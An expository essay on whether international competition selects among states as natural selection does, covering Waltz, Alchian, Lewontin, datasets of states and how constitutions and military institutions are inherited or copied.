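# Whether states can undergo natural selection

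## The claim that competition selects among states

Natural selection is a change in the make-up of a population that occurs because members with some heritable traits survive or reproduce more than others. Biologists developed the idea for organisms, but students of international politics have long used similar language about states. On this view, competition eliminates badly adapted states, much as a market eliminates unprofitable firms, and leaves those whose institutions and policies suited their surroundings. The comparison is appealing because today's roughly two hundred states are the survivors and successors of many kingdoms, city-states, principalities and empires.

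Whether competition literally selects among states is harder to establish. Competition might change what states are like by removing some and multiplying others, which would be natural selection as biologists understand it. It might also change them through other processes, such as copying or planning, that are only described in the same terms.

### Waltz's argument

The best-known version of the claim comes from Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded the neorealist school. Earlier realists, above all Hans Morgenthau, had attributed recurring wars to human nature and its lust for power, and had treated each government as a single rational actor. Rendall (2022) recounts in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* that by the 1970s more and more scholars doubted that governments were either rational or unitary. Waltz built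 a theory that required neither assumption.

The argument starts from anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above states to enforce promises or rescue the weak. Each state must therefore look after itself. Waltz assumes that states want at least to survive, but not that they calculate well. Some states, through foresight, habit or luck, act in ways that suit these conditions and do relatively well. The others either copy them or, in Waltz's phrase, "fall by the wayside". In both cases the remaining states grow more alike, and they can behave prudently even if no leader reasoned out why they should. According to Rendall, Waltz expected the survivors to put expedience before ideology, limit their dependence on others, and avoid cooperation from which a partner would gain more.

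Waltz named the two mechanisms competition and socialization. Rendall takes competition to mean the elimination of states and socialization to mean imitation of the successful ones. Waltz defines the terms slightly differently. For him, socialization is pressure to conform to the ways of the group, and competition also drives rivals to copy whatever works best. One of his examples of socialization was early Soviet diplomacy. The Bolsheviks at first scorned diplomatic convention, but by the Genoa conference of 1922 they were bargaining much as other governments did.

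On either reading, only half of the argument requires any state to disappear. This complicates the evidence, because copying alone would make states more alike even if none ever died. Waltz granted that modern states seldom die, and partly for this reason Rendall proposes that competition rewards influence among the great powers rather than survival.

### Firms, travellers and coin-tossers

Rendall traces Waltz's reasoning about states to the work on firms by three mid-twentieth-century economists, Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman, but notes that *Theory of International Politics* cites none of them. The debt is therefore inferred from resemblance, though the inference is strong. Waltz compared states with firms, wrote of selection and death rates, and observed that firms may "blunder along" and leave the market to sort out which of them happen to operate intelligently. The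 economists had faced the same difficulty a generation earlier, when evidence accumulated that managers did not make the calculations that textbooks attributed to them.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that when the future is uncertain, managers cannot "maximize profit", however well they calculate. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. If one option offers a high average profit with a large risk and another offers a lower average with a small risk, neither is the maximum. Survival therefore depends on a weaker standard, the profit a firm actually makes. Firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever they were trying to do. The standard is also relative, as in a race, where the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf.

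To isolate the effect, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might well call them wise. If the petrol moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers start up again, and the pattern of travel changes although no traveller has changed course. In Alchian's terms, the travellers were adopted by the environment rather than adapting to it.

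So survivors may be merely lucky, and a long life is weak evidence of merit. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. By Alchian's figures, a hundred-odd of the million pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand. The chance that a pair has not yet drawn level after *N* tosses is about √(2/(π*N*)). Ten years is about 105 million tosses, so the chance is about 8 in 100,000, or roughly 80 pairs. Because the chance falls only with the square root of *N*, a game a hundred times as long would leave a tenth as many pairs. Alchian concluded that, from the age of a firm alone, "no inference whatever can be drawn until the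 number of original participants is known". The same caution applies to the age of a state such as France or Denmark.

*One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of Alchian's early career, notes that evolutionary economists see his article as a revival of their own tradition, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximize. Alchian's text favours the first, more modest reading. He warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting selection to carry firms to the best possible action, since selection can only favour actions that somebody has tried. Waltz's theory can likewise be read strongly, as claiming that selection makes states behave as if they were rational, or weakly, as claiming only that states suffer for being imprudent.

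Alchian wrote that in economics, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. But a firm that copies a rival's pricing is not the rival's offspring, and critics soon pointed to the lack of births. In 1952 Edith Penrose objected, in a passage that Rendall quotes, that nothing in the "reproductive processes of firms" ensures a constant surplus of firms over the number that can survive. Rendall thinks the objection is even stronger against neorealism.

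### Lewontin's three principles

To judge how much weight it carries, one needs a statement of what natural selection requires. The usual starting point is the one that Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave as the logical skeleton of Darwin's argument. It has three principles:

1. "Different individuals in a population have different morphologies, physiologies, and behaviors." Lewontin's label for this is phenotypic variation, a phenotype being the traits that an individual actually displays.
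2. "Different phenotypes have different rates of survival and reproduction in different environments." This is differential fitness.
3. Lewontin also requires "a correlation between parents and offspring in the contribution of each to future generations". In short, fitness is heritable.

While all three hold, Lewontin wrote, a population will undergo evolutionary change.

One of his own examples is an experiment with RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA into a test tube with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical present, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0.

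Suppose the tube starts with 1,000 ordinary molecules and one mutant. These starting numbers are invented, but the growth rates are the measured ones. After 41 minutes the ordinary molecules have doubled ten times, to about 1.02 million. The mutant has doubled twenty and a half times, to about 1.48 million, and its share has risen from one in a thousand to 59 per cent. After another 41 minutes its share exceeds 99.9 per cent. All three principles hold, because the molecules differ, the difference affects how fast they multiply, and copies resemble their templates. Without the inhibitor, both kinds double every minute. The molecules still differ and copies still resemble their templates, but the difference no longer affects how fast they multiply, so the mutant stays at one in a thousand for as long as the materials last.

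The RNA molecules could undergo selection without any being destroyed or anything running short. Lewontin uses bacteria to show that scarcity is unnecessary. Two strains with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. So Penrose's objection, if it is about overcrowding, does not rule out selection among states. Selection among the RNA molecules does require that some are copied more than others and that the copies resemble the originals. But Waltz says a good deal about states failing and very little about them reproducing.

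Lewontin's three principles do not refer to genes or to living things. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and allowed that a population would evolve whether parents and offspring resembled each other through genes or through culture. He therefore argued that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve", and went on to consider molecules, cells, populations and species. States could in principle join this list, but they would have to be shown to have these three properties. Lewontin observed that biologists in 1970 had plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism, but almost no direct verification of it.

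Some criticism of Lewontin's principles bears on states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes that the principles do not specify where a population begins and ends. It also describes populations that evolve without meeting the conditions, and others that meet them but do not evolve. Lewontin himself changed the wording. In a 1978 version, offspring must inherit traits rather than fitness, and must resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. This condition would be hard to meet for a new state whose founders took their constitution from one country and their army from another.

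The same entry distinguishes a narrow use of "natural selection", for the sorting step alone, from a broad one that covers Darwin's whole cycle of variation, sorting and inheritance. Much of the disagreement over states comes from switching between the two uses. A war may select among states in the narrow sense without later states inheriting the survivors' traits.

### Four processes under one name

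Writers who speak of the "evolution" of states may mean any of four processes, which leave different traces in the historical record.

Waltz's phrase about states falling by the wayside brings elimination to mind. In 416 BC Athens demanded the submission of Melos, a small island that wished to stay neutral in the war with Sparta. The Melians refused, hoping for Spartan help. The Athenians besieged the city, killed the men, enslaved the women and children and sent their own settlers. Rendall points out that such defiance is a problem for theories in which states rationally maximize their security, but not for Waltz's, which predicts only that imprudent states will be punished. The destruction of one city is not enough for selection, though. Defiant states would have to perish more often than compliant ones over many cases, and the difference between them would have to persist in the surviving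 states or their successors.

A state that emulates another changes but continues to exist. After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers adopted much of what had made the French formidable, including the idea of an army drawn from the whole nation. Prussia introduced universal military service in 1814. Rendall gives the longer-term example of French nationalism, which Germany copied before a united, nationalistic Germany eclipsed France. Nationalism spread even as France, the first state to have it, lost ground, which would be hard to explain by looking only at which states rose and fell.

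The mix of states can also change by chance, which biologists call drift. In the spring of 1940 Germany invaded Norway and Belgium but not Sweden or Switzerland, although all four had declared themselves neutral. John Setear, whom Rendall quotes, asks whether the Swiss and the Swedes had really conducted their foreign policies with so much more skill than the Belgians and the Norwegians. He thinks geography is the better explanation. Belgium lay on the way to France, and Norway's coast mattered to Germany's supply of iron ore. The outcome was not purely chance, because location is not random and Swiss military preparations may have mattered. But to the extent that the invasions had nothing to do with the quality of the four policies, they are not evidence of which policy was fitter. If Belgium and Norway had never recovered their independence, their institutions would have disappeared from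 the population without having been any worse.

In deliberate choice, leaders design and adopt a change based on the consequences they expect. The delegates who met at Philadelphia in 1787 thought that the American confederation was too weak to raise revenue or defend itself, debated the likely effects of alternatives, and wrote a new constitution before any conqueror had tested the old one. They borrowed freely from other governments, so choice and emulation can overlap, but the two differ in how much the adopters foresee. A copier can adopt a practice because it is associated with success, without knowing why it works, and Alchian thought that much business imitation worked this way.

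### Who reasons this way now

Few scholars have taken up Waltz's argument that competition eliminates states. Rendall notes that most of his successors dropped the evolutionary logic and assumed instead that states pursue security rationally. John Mearsheimer does this in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the leading statement of "offensive" realism. His great powers compete as fiercely as Waltz's, but they do so because they calculate that power makes them safe. Barry Posen and João Resende-Santos developed Waltz's argument that states copy their rivals. Posen explained the spread of the mass army after the French Revolution by the pressure on rivals to match it, and Resende-Santos studied how Chile, Argentina and Brazil rebuilt their armies on European models. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly comes closest to describing selection itself. In his account of Europe since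 990, rulers who could extract men and money for war built states that outlasted or absorbed their neighbours, and the national state eventually displaced the city-state and the empire. But he also attributes much of this change to copying and bargaining.

Evolutionary biology has had little part in these debates. In *Evolution in International Relations*, Garlick (2025) finds that scholars of international relations and scholars of evolution pay little attention to each other's fields and argues that they should pay more. He starts from people, reasoning that evolved human nature affects how nations deal with one another because nations consist of human beings. He draws on evolutionary psychology, neuroscience and comparisons with other great apes to show the role of emotion, status and group loyalty. All of this could be true even if no state had ever undergone natural selection. Rendall,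 by contrast, sets genetic selection aside and calls his argument "strictly analogical", so the population he has in mind is one of states.

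## Which states count, and how much they differ

Waltz's argument is about a population of states, so testing it requires a list of those states and when each began and ended. Several such lists exist. For 1820, the longest has more than nine times as many entries as the one scholars have used most.

### Counting states

The easiest way to count today's states is by United Nations membership, which gives 193. This doesn't work for years before 1945, and even after that, the date a state joined is a poor guide to when it began. Switzerland joined only in 2002, long after it became a state. Ukraine and Byelorussia (now Belarus) were founding members, although Moscow ran their foreign policy.

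Most statistical research on war has relied instead on the Correlates of War Project, which the American political scientist J. David Singer founded in the 1960s to collect data on wars since 1816. The project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) counts a state before 1920 only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France. Singer and Melvin Small had first asked whether most other governments recognised a state, but found that "as Britain and France went, so went the majority". From 1920 a state qualifies by belonging to the League of Nations or the UN, whatever its size, or by having 500,000 people and missions from any two major powers.

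Small and Singer then made exceptions case by case. They left out interwar India, a League member that did not control its own foreign policy, and Manchukuo, the puppet state that Japan set up in north-east China. They included Outer Mongolia, although the Soviet Union was the only major power to recognise it, because they judged it at least as independent as Panama. A population threshold of one million would have excluded Hanover, Paraguay and Uruguay for the whole period before 1920.

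In *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* (2013), the political scientists Ryan Griffiths and Charles Butcher present a new list of states. They object to the older list's diplomatic test, which ties a state's existence to the arrival of European envoys, and to its inconsistency about size. Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, qualifies today through the UN, but a kingdom of 400,000 people in 1850 did not. Tonga enters the older list, the Correlates of War, in 1999, when it joined the UN. The new dataset also counts it as a state from 1845 to 1900, when it came under British protection.

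Butcher and Griffiths (2020) set out the current criteria in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*. A state must have at least 10,000 people, autonomy over a specific population, and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors. They lowered the population requirement from 100,000 and searched more thoroughly, which raised the total for 1816–2016 from 363 states to 482. The Asian Review of Books gives their comparison for 1820 in its review of *Before Colonization*, the book they based on this work.

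| List | Main test | States in 1820 | States now |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Admission by existing members | None | 193 |
| Correlates of War Project | Population and diplomatic missions, or UN membership | 23 | 195 (the UN's members, Taiwan and Kosovo) |
| Butcher and Griffiths | 10,000 people, autonomy, sovereignty | About 219 | 193 to 196 |

The number of states has grown more than eightfold in two centuries on the Correlates of War list, but has shrunk slightly on the broader one. Butcher and Griffiths (2025), in *Before Colonization*, attribute the difference to regions that the older lists left blank. South Asia, West Africa and Southeast Asia had many states, and European colonisers ended most of them. Anyone who looks for selection in the Correlates of War list will therefore miss the largest wave of eliminations in the period. The two counts converge around the First World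 War, by which time colonisation had removed most of the states that the Correlates of War list omits.

Even the broader list leaves out what Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, calls "territorial contenders", which control a populated territory without diplomatic recognition. Including them greatly enlarges the population. Lemke also counts Somalia as dying in 1991, when its central government collapsed, although it never lost its UN seat. Bremer and Ghosn, in *Defining states*, would treat statehood as a matter of degree rather than apply a yes-or-no test. The debate was still going on in December 2025, when Diehl, Goertz and colleagues, including Butcher, Griffiths, Lemke and other compilers of such data, published *Conceptualizing and Operationalizing the "Interstate System"*.

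### What makes it the same state

Each of the 482 states in the newer dataset is one unbroken period of independence. Gianyar, a small kingdom on Bali, appears three times because it lost its independence in 1842, 1883 and 1900, and regained it after the first two losses. The Correlates of War Project likewise gives a second record to a state that leaves the system and returns.

A state's period of independence is only one possible unit of selection. Competition might instead remove governments, constitutions, or single practices such as conscription, and these last for very different lengths of time. Since 1816 France has kept most of its European territory while passing through two monarchies, an empire, the Vichy regime and four republics. A list of constitutions would therefore record several endings over a period in which a list of states would show one France, interrupted during the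 German occupation. Conscription spread to Prussia and other states without any state having to begin or end.

Germany's history from 1871 to 1990 shows how much the number of state births and deaths depends on the rule for counting them. The Correlates of War list counts the German Empire as Prussia enlarged, so Baden and Württemberg end on 18 January 1871 but Prussia continues. Germany ends with the defeat of 1945. West and East Germany enter in the 1950s, both end on 2 October 1990, and the old Germany returns the next day. From 1945 to 1990, that makes three deaths and three births, if a return counts as a birth. A widely used alternative list by Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward has two deaths and two births, because West Germany continues past 1990 on the grounds that East Germany joined it under the existing West German constitution. West Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1973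 that the German Reich had survived its defeat and that the Federal Republic was the same state. If the court was right, there was one death and one birth, both East Germany's.

Compilers agree more about the Soviet Union. The Correlates of War Project uses one code for tsarist Russia, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia. Butcher and Griffiths also treat Belarus as having seceded from a state that continued, "albeit transformed", as Russia. They classify the end of Austria-Hungary in 1918 as a dissolution because it is harder to argue that the empire survived as Austria, though they admit that the line between secession and dissolution is fuzzy. Size may explain much of the difference. Russia kept about three-quarters of the Soviet Union's land and half its people, while Austria kept roughly an eighth of the empire's people.

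If Russia is the same state as the Soviet Union, the break-up of 1991 produced fourteen new or restored states and no deaths. If it is a different state, the break-up counts as one death and fifteen births. UN records show only twelve new members, because Russia took over the Soviet seat and Ukraine and Belarus already had their own.

The usual rule is a problem for anyone who cites the Soviet collapse as a case of competition eliminating an unfit state, because the state survived on both lists. Its political and economic system disappeared, along with its control over the other republics.

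Poland raises a different problem. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of it in 1795, but both datasets begin in 1816, so neither records its death. Poland became independent again in November 1918, and the Correlates of War Project dates its entry to 3 November, revised from 1 January 1919. Yet in 1966 the Polish state celebrated a thousand years of history, according to *A world of nations and states is here to stay* in Engelsberg Ideas, even though its borders had included Lithuania in 1634 and moved west after the Second World War. Language, religion and memory did sustain a Polish nation through the nineteenth century. But for most of that time no independent Polish government raised taxes or an army, so there was no Polish state to compete with others. For Waltz's claim, the years without independence have to count as a gap.

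Mergers also inflate the figures. In the newer dataset, nine small German states die on 18 August 1866, when they signed an alliance with Prussia that led to the North German Confederation. Four Māori polities end on 28 October 1835, when a group of northern chiefs declared the independence of a united New Zealand, and a single New Zealand replaces them until 1840. The declared confederation never governed in practice, so these four deaths and one birth resulted more from the declaration than from any contest.

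A continuous period of independence still seems the best unit for testing whether competition eliminates states, because conquest ends it. It is the wrong unit for claims about democracy, central planning or mass armies, because states can adopt and abandon these without losing independence.

### One population or several

Natural selection takes place within a population, and a set of two hundred states need not be one. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), suggests asking how far one member's reproductive success reduces another's. This can range from every extra descendant of one member meaning one fewer for another, to each member's numbers growing or shrinking independently. Selection is possible even in the second case, as Lewontin showed with his example of two strains of bacteria in plentiful broth. Waltz's argument also requires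 that states be able to ruin one another.

In the early nineteenth century most states could do that only to their neighbours. Bali alone had at least eight kingdoms in the newer dataset. Jembrana drops out of it in 1821 and returns in 1849, the year its neighbour Buleleng drops out after a Dutch invasion. Balinese rulers usually gained at each other's expense, but this made no difference to Brunswick or to the Benin Empire in West Africa. The 219 states of 1820 are better described as several regional populations, loosely connected by trade and a few far-reaching European empires.

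Those empires joined the populations together, mostly by destroying the states in them. In *The State Made the System and the System Made the State*, Griffiths and McCall (2026) propose measuring the change by "interaction capacity", meaning how easily people, goods and ideas can move within a system. They argue that the higher it is, the more a state needs recognition by an established "club" of states. By that standard there has been one worldwide club since about the First World War.

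Today's states form one population in that they recognise, trade with and copy one another, but they are not all competitors. When Ghana grows richer, Norway loses nothing and may gain a customer. States do compete for territory, since land that one state takes is lost by another, but the most likely rivals are neighbours. If a population means states that gain when others in it lose, today's states are closer to a set of regional rivalries, with a few great powers that compete almost everywhere.

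### Differences that can be passed on

States differ most obviously in size. India has about 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu about ten thousand. Size affects power and may affect survival, but it is a poor candidate for a trait that selection could build on. When a state splits, its successors divide its population and land, whereas each can keep the whole legal code. Size is also partly the result of earlier success, as when Prussia grew by absorbing its neighbours, so if large states last longer, the reason may be whatever made them large.

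The more promising differences are in how states are organised. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, China a one-party state and Norway a parliamentary democracy. South Korea conscripts its young men, Britain relies on volunteers, and Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948. A new state of any size could adopt any of these arrangements from an old one.

States varied more in the nineteenth century. Griffiths (2025), in *Colonization*, describes centralisation as rulers stripping local actors of the autonomy to make their own laws, levy their own taxes and keep their own troops. Most of the states that he and Butcher studied in Asia and West Africa were not centralised. Their rulers governed through vassals and had less authority farther from the capital, so borders were vague and two rulers might both claim the same district. A well-known theory holds that war and trade pushed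 European rulers to centralise. Butcher and Griffiths find that elsewhere these pressures broke states up about as often as they centralised them. On the coast of northern Sumatra, for example, the pepper trade enriched dozens of local rajas, who drew away from the Sultanate of Aceh.

The choice of list also affects how much this trait appears to vary. A list that requires diplomatic missions with Britain and France leaves out most of the states that ruled through vassals, so states look more uniform than they were. Centralised rule was common in Europe and East Asia, and rule through vassals was common in most other places. Much of the variation was therefore between regional populations whose members seldom met, and less of it was between neighbours who fought each other.

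Survey data give a measure of cultural differences. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, wanted to know whether competition between large human groups could act on culture. They took answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust, and compared pairs of neighbouring countries. Their statistic, *F*ST, comes from population genetics and is the share of all the variation that lies between groups. For a yes-or-no question in two countries of equal size it is

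*F*ST = variance of the two national shares ÷ *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the average share answering yes. On average Bell and colleagues found a value of about 0.08 for culture and about 0.005 for genes. Suppose that 64 per cent of one country agree with a statement and 36 per cent of its neighbour do. The average is 0.5, the variance is 0.14² or 0.0196, and *F*ST is 0.0196 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.08. The genetic figure corresponds to a split of roughly 53.5 to 46.5 per cent.

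So more than nine-tenths of the cultural variation lay within countries, but the cultural differences between groups, on which competition could act, were over ten times as large as the genetic differences. In *Beyond WEIRD Psychology* (2020), Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues later applied the same statistic to about 80 countries and ranked them by their cultural distance from the United States and from China. Both studies measured people's values, such as their views of religion and child-rearing, rather than government policies, and neither tested whether a country's average values affect how long its state lasts.

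### A common template

Other sociologists emphasise how alike states have become. John Meyer, John Boli, George Thomas and Francisco Ramirez (1997), in *World Society and the Nation-State*, imagine that explorers discover a society on an unknown island. Before long, they argue, it would have a government with the usual ministries, a seat at the UN, economic statistics and citizens with familiar rights. The island's leaders would be following a model of what a proper state has, which international organisations, experts and professional bodies spread around the world, and local needs would explain little of the result.

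Waltz also expected states to become alike, but he thought they would do so by copying what wins. Meyer and his colleagues argue that states copy what is considered legitimate, whether or not it helps and even when no rival threatens them.

As states become more alike, whatever the cause, competition has less variation to act on. A hypothetical trait might raise a state's chance of surviving some period from 60 to 90 per cent. If 100 of 200 states have the trait, 90 of them survive along with 60 of the others, and the trait's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If 190 have it, 171 survive along with 6 of the others, and the share rises only from 95 to 96.6 per cent. If all 200 have it, 20 still die, but the share stays at 100 per cent. The trait gives the same survival advantage in each case. In general, the change in its share depends on the covariance between trait and fitness, which must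 be small when the trait hardly varies.

How closely states follow the template is open to dispute. Meyer and his colleagues themselves stress that governments often adopt its formal rules without carrying them out, for example by making school compulsory where there are too few schools. Two states with nearly identical constitutions may differ greatly in whether officials collect taxes or soldiers obey orders, which could well affect their survival. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) compared seven waves of the World Values Survey from 1981 to 2022 and found that countries' values had moved apart, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, while neighbouring countries had grown more alike.

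## What states inherit, and from whom

Whether a victory in war affects what later states are like depends on inheritance, which biologists measure as a statistical resemblance between parents and offspring. The measure can apply to states if one can say which are parents and which are offspring.

### Measuring resemblance

In this invented example, five states each give rise to one new state, and we compare how centralised all ten states are by the share of all taxes each central government collects.

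| Family | Parent's central share of taxes | Offspring's central share of taxes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 58% |
| C | 60% | 54% |
| D | 70% | 68% |
| E | 80% | 70% |

Parents and offspring both average 60 per cent. Their resemblance is the slope of the line that best predicts the offspring's figure from the parent's:

slope = Σ(parent − 60)(offspring − 60) ÷ Σ(parent − 60)² = 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5.

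A parent ten points above the average therefore tends to have offspring five points above it. Now suppose that a war destroys A, B and C before they leave any offspring. The survivors, D and E, average 75 per cent, which is 15 points above the original average. The line predicts that their offspring will average 67.5 per cent, so half of the gain carries over. With a slope of zero the offspring would average 60 per cent, as if the war had never happened, and with a slope of one they would keep all 15 points. Animal and plant breeders use the same rule:

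change in the next generation = slope × advantage of the selected parents.

A positive slope does not prove that anything passed from parent to offspring. A new state usually occupies land next to its parent or inside it, and faces the same neighbours, climate and trade routes. If dangerous surroundings push any government to centralise, parents and offspring will resemble each other even if each centralised independently. Biologists can separate inheritance from shared environment by giving young animals to foster parents. Researchers who study states have to look for historical accidents that had a similar effect.

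### A state and its own past

In the simplest case, a state inherits traits from itself as it was some decades earlier. Rendall argues that selection cannot favour a trait unless its bearers keep it long enough to gain a consistent advantage from it. In organisms, genes provide this continuity. Economists who study the evolution of firms give the same role to routines and institutions. For states, Rendall proposes lasting material resources, such as coal, and "strategic culture". Strategic culture covers a state's beliefs and preferences about international relations and the institutions that embody them. Those institutions also govern how a state chooses its leaders, so new leaders tend to share their predecessors' outlook.

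Some of Rendall's cases fit this well. He attributes Russia's long survival as a great power to an imperialist ideology and institutions that date from early modern times. The United States fits less well. By his account, it had the means of a great power by the end of the nineteenth century but lacked the will to use them fully until the 1940s, when it built the ideology and further institutions to match. That was a large change within a decade or so, and Germany and Japan changed as much after 1945. Strategic culture is also hard to observe directly, and a scholar who infers it from a state's conduct cannot then use it to explain that conduct.

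*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, analyses national constitutions written since 1789 to find what makes them last longer or end sooner. It puts their life expectancy at about nineteen years, which is also how long Thomas Jefferson thought a constitution should last. At that rate, a state independent since 1816 would have had about ten constitutions.

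The average lifespan of a constitution varies a good deal by region. Early figures from the same project, in the University of Illinois' *well constituted constitutions* (2007), were about 10 years for Africa and 12.4 for Latin America. Brian Christopher Jones, a legal scholar at Liverpool, counted 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America, which lasted 43 years on average. Ginsburg and Melton found that only 14 of about 900 constitutions had reached their hundredth year, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

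Constitutions are also least stable when states compete most fiercely. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, found that wars and other crises destabilise them. This is a problem for the claim that war selects among constitutions, because a defeated state's constitution may disappear, as selection would require, even though the state survives and adopts a new one.

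Much of a state can survive a change of constitution, however. Napoleon's civil code of 1804 has stayed in force under every French constitution since, though later legislators have amended it heavily. A state's legal codes, tax offices and officer corps may therefore be better analogues of genes than its constitution. But persistence does only part of what inheritance does in organisms, because it lets a state keep an advantage without passing it on to another state.

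### Colonies, secessions and successors

A state can produce another by founding a colony that later becomes independent, or by losing a province. The new state starts with some of the old one's institutions and officials. Its judges know the existing law and its clerks know the existing tax forms, so it resembles its parent at first unless someone works to change it.

India, Pakistan and Bangladesh show how long inherited laws can last. British officials gave India a penal code in 1860. Independent India kept it, with amendments, until July 2024, and Pakistan and Bangladesh still use versions of it. But the three states have had very different political histories, including long periods of military rule in Pakistan and Bangladesh, so whether they resemble Britain or one another depends on which trait is compared.

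Cameroon comes close to a fostering experiment. It was a German colony until the First World War, after which Britain and France divided it. The British part acquired English common law, and the much larger French part French civil law. Part of the British territory joined the independent French-speaking state in 1961, and the two legal systems still operate in different regions. In 2016 lawyers in the English-speaking regions went on strike because the government was sending French-trained judges to their courts. The courts differ because different countries ruled the regions between the wars. Current conditions can hardly explain the difference, since the regions have shared a government for six decades.

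The Soviet republics kept less in common. Ukraine governed itself under an amended Soviet-era constitution until 1996, and Belarus still calls its security service the KGB. Several Central Asian presidents of the 1990s had previously run the Communist Party in the same republic. But the Baltic states soon became parliamentary democracies with market economies. Latvia went back to its own constitution of 1922, and its leaders regarded the country as the pre-war republic restored. If so, its parent was an earlier Latvia rather than the Soviet Union.

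The fifteen Soviet successor states are not enough to estimate a parent-offspring slope, because they all have the same parent and its value never varies. One can still ask whether they resemble one another more than they resemble, say, former British colonies. They may well do so in the design of their security services. In form of government, however, Estonia and Turkmenistan differ about as much as any two states do.

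Daughter states that become important are rarer still. Rendall calls this kind of reproduction "having babies", a phrase that goes back to the philosopher Elliott Sober. Britain and the United States are the only indisputable case Rendall finds of a great power whose daughter state also became one, and a single case is not enough to show that daughter states tend to inherit great-power status.

### A family tree of constitutions

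Written constitutions offer a way to look for descent across many states at once. Rockmore, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *The Cultural Evolution of National Constitutions*, analysed the texts of 591 constitutions from 1789 to 2008. They cut each text into blocks of 500 words and used a statistical program to find 100 "topics", which are sets of words that tend to occur together. An expert in constitutional law then labelled the topics. In one of the most common, the words "people", "socialist" and "revolution" have heavy weight. Describing each constitution by its proportions of these topics makes it possible to calculate how far apart any two are.

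The team built two kinds of family tree. In the simpler one, the parent of a constitution is whichever earlier constitution lies closest to it. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) log [*P*(*i*) ÷ *Q*(*i*)],

where *P*(*i*) is the weight of topic *i* in the new text and *Q*(*i*) its weight in the old one. If both texts divide equally between two topics, the divergence is zero. If the old text divides 90 to 10 and the new one 50 to 50, it is about 0.51. This method gives every constitution exactly one parent, however many the drafters consulted.

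The second method allows a constitution to have several parents. Whenever a topic features strongly in an earlier and a later constitution, it may have passed from the earlier to the later. A program then searches for the network of links that would most probably produce the observed order in which constitutions took up each topic. By this method, a constitution has 8.8 parents on average. Rockmore and colleagues call constitutions "cultural recombinants".

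Having so many parents weakens inheritance from any one of them. If drafters took a provision from one of nine unrelated constitutions picked at random, the expected slope on each of the nine would be about one-ninth. If one constitution had an advantage because its provisions worked well together, that combination would usually break up in the next generation.

The number of offspring varies far more than the number of parents. The most prolific text is Paraguay's constitution of 1813, with 70 descendants, while the American constitution has 20. But the most prominent topic in Paraguay's text is generic legal vocabulary, and Rockmore and colleagues judge the constitution's influence to have been "more formal than substantive". They also find that the distribution of offspring fits a process in which drafters are more likely to use a constitution the more often others have used it. In such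 a process, an early constitution can gain a large lead even if it is no better than its rivals.

The links show similarity rather than descent, as Rockmore and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that the 24 offspring of Micronesia's 1990 constitution belong to the American one, which Micronesia's drafters followed closely. Switzerland's 1848 constitution has two parents in the network, Liberia's of 1847 and El Salvador's of 1843, probably because the three were written within a few years of each other. Shared ancestry may also contribute, since the Swiss and the Liberians both borrowed from the United States. Canada's only parent is the American constitution, although the Canadian text of 1791 was an Act of the British Parliament. Britain has no single written constitution, so the method cannot detect what its former colonies took from it.

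One result probably survives these errors. When the team grouped the constitutions by their links, the groups matched periods, with breaks around 1937 and 1968. If drafters had relied mainly on their own country's past, or on that of its former ruler, the groups would probably have matched countries or empires. Some of the pattern may come from the method, because texts written around the same time share a vocabulary. Still, it suggests that drafters borrow from constitutions of their own time at least as much as from inherited ones.

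### Prussian helmets in Chile

Military history also has many examples of states copying from states that are not their parents. In 1885 Chile hired Emil Körner, a Prussian artillery captain, to teach at its military school. Chile had recently beaten Peru and Bolivia with an army on the French model, but Prussia had beaten France in 1870–71, and Chile feared its neighbours. Over the next two decades Chile brought in German instructors and adopted a general staff, conscription and spiked helmets. Argentina also hired German officers, while Peru hired French ones.

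Chilean officers then trained the armies of Ecuador, Colombia and El Salvador, so a Colombian cadet might learn Prussian drill from a Chilean who had learned it from a German. Chile does not descend from Prussia by any definition. It had been a Spanish colony and took its language and much of its law from Spain, but its army resembled Prussia's far more closely than Spain's.

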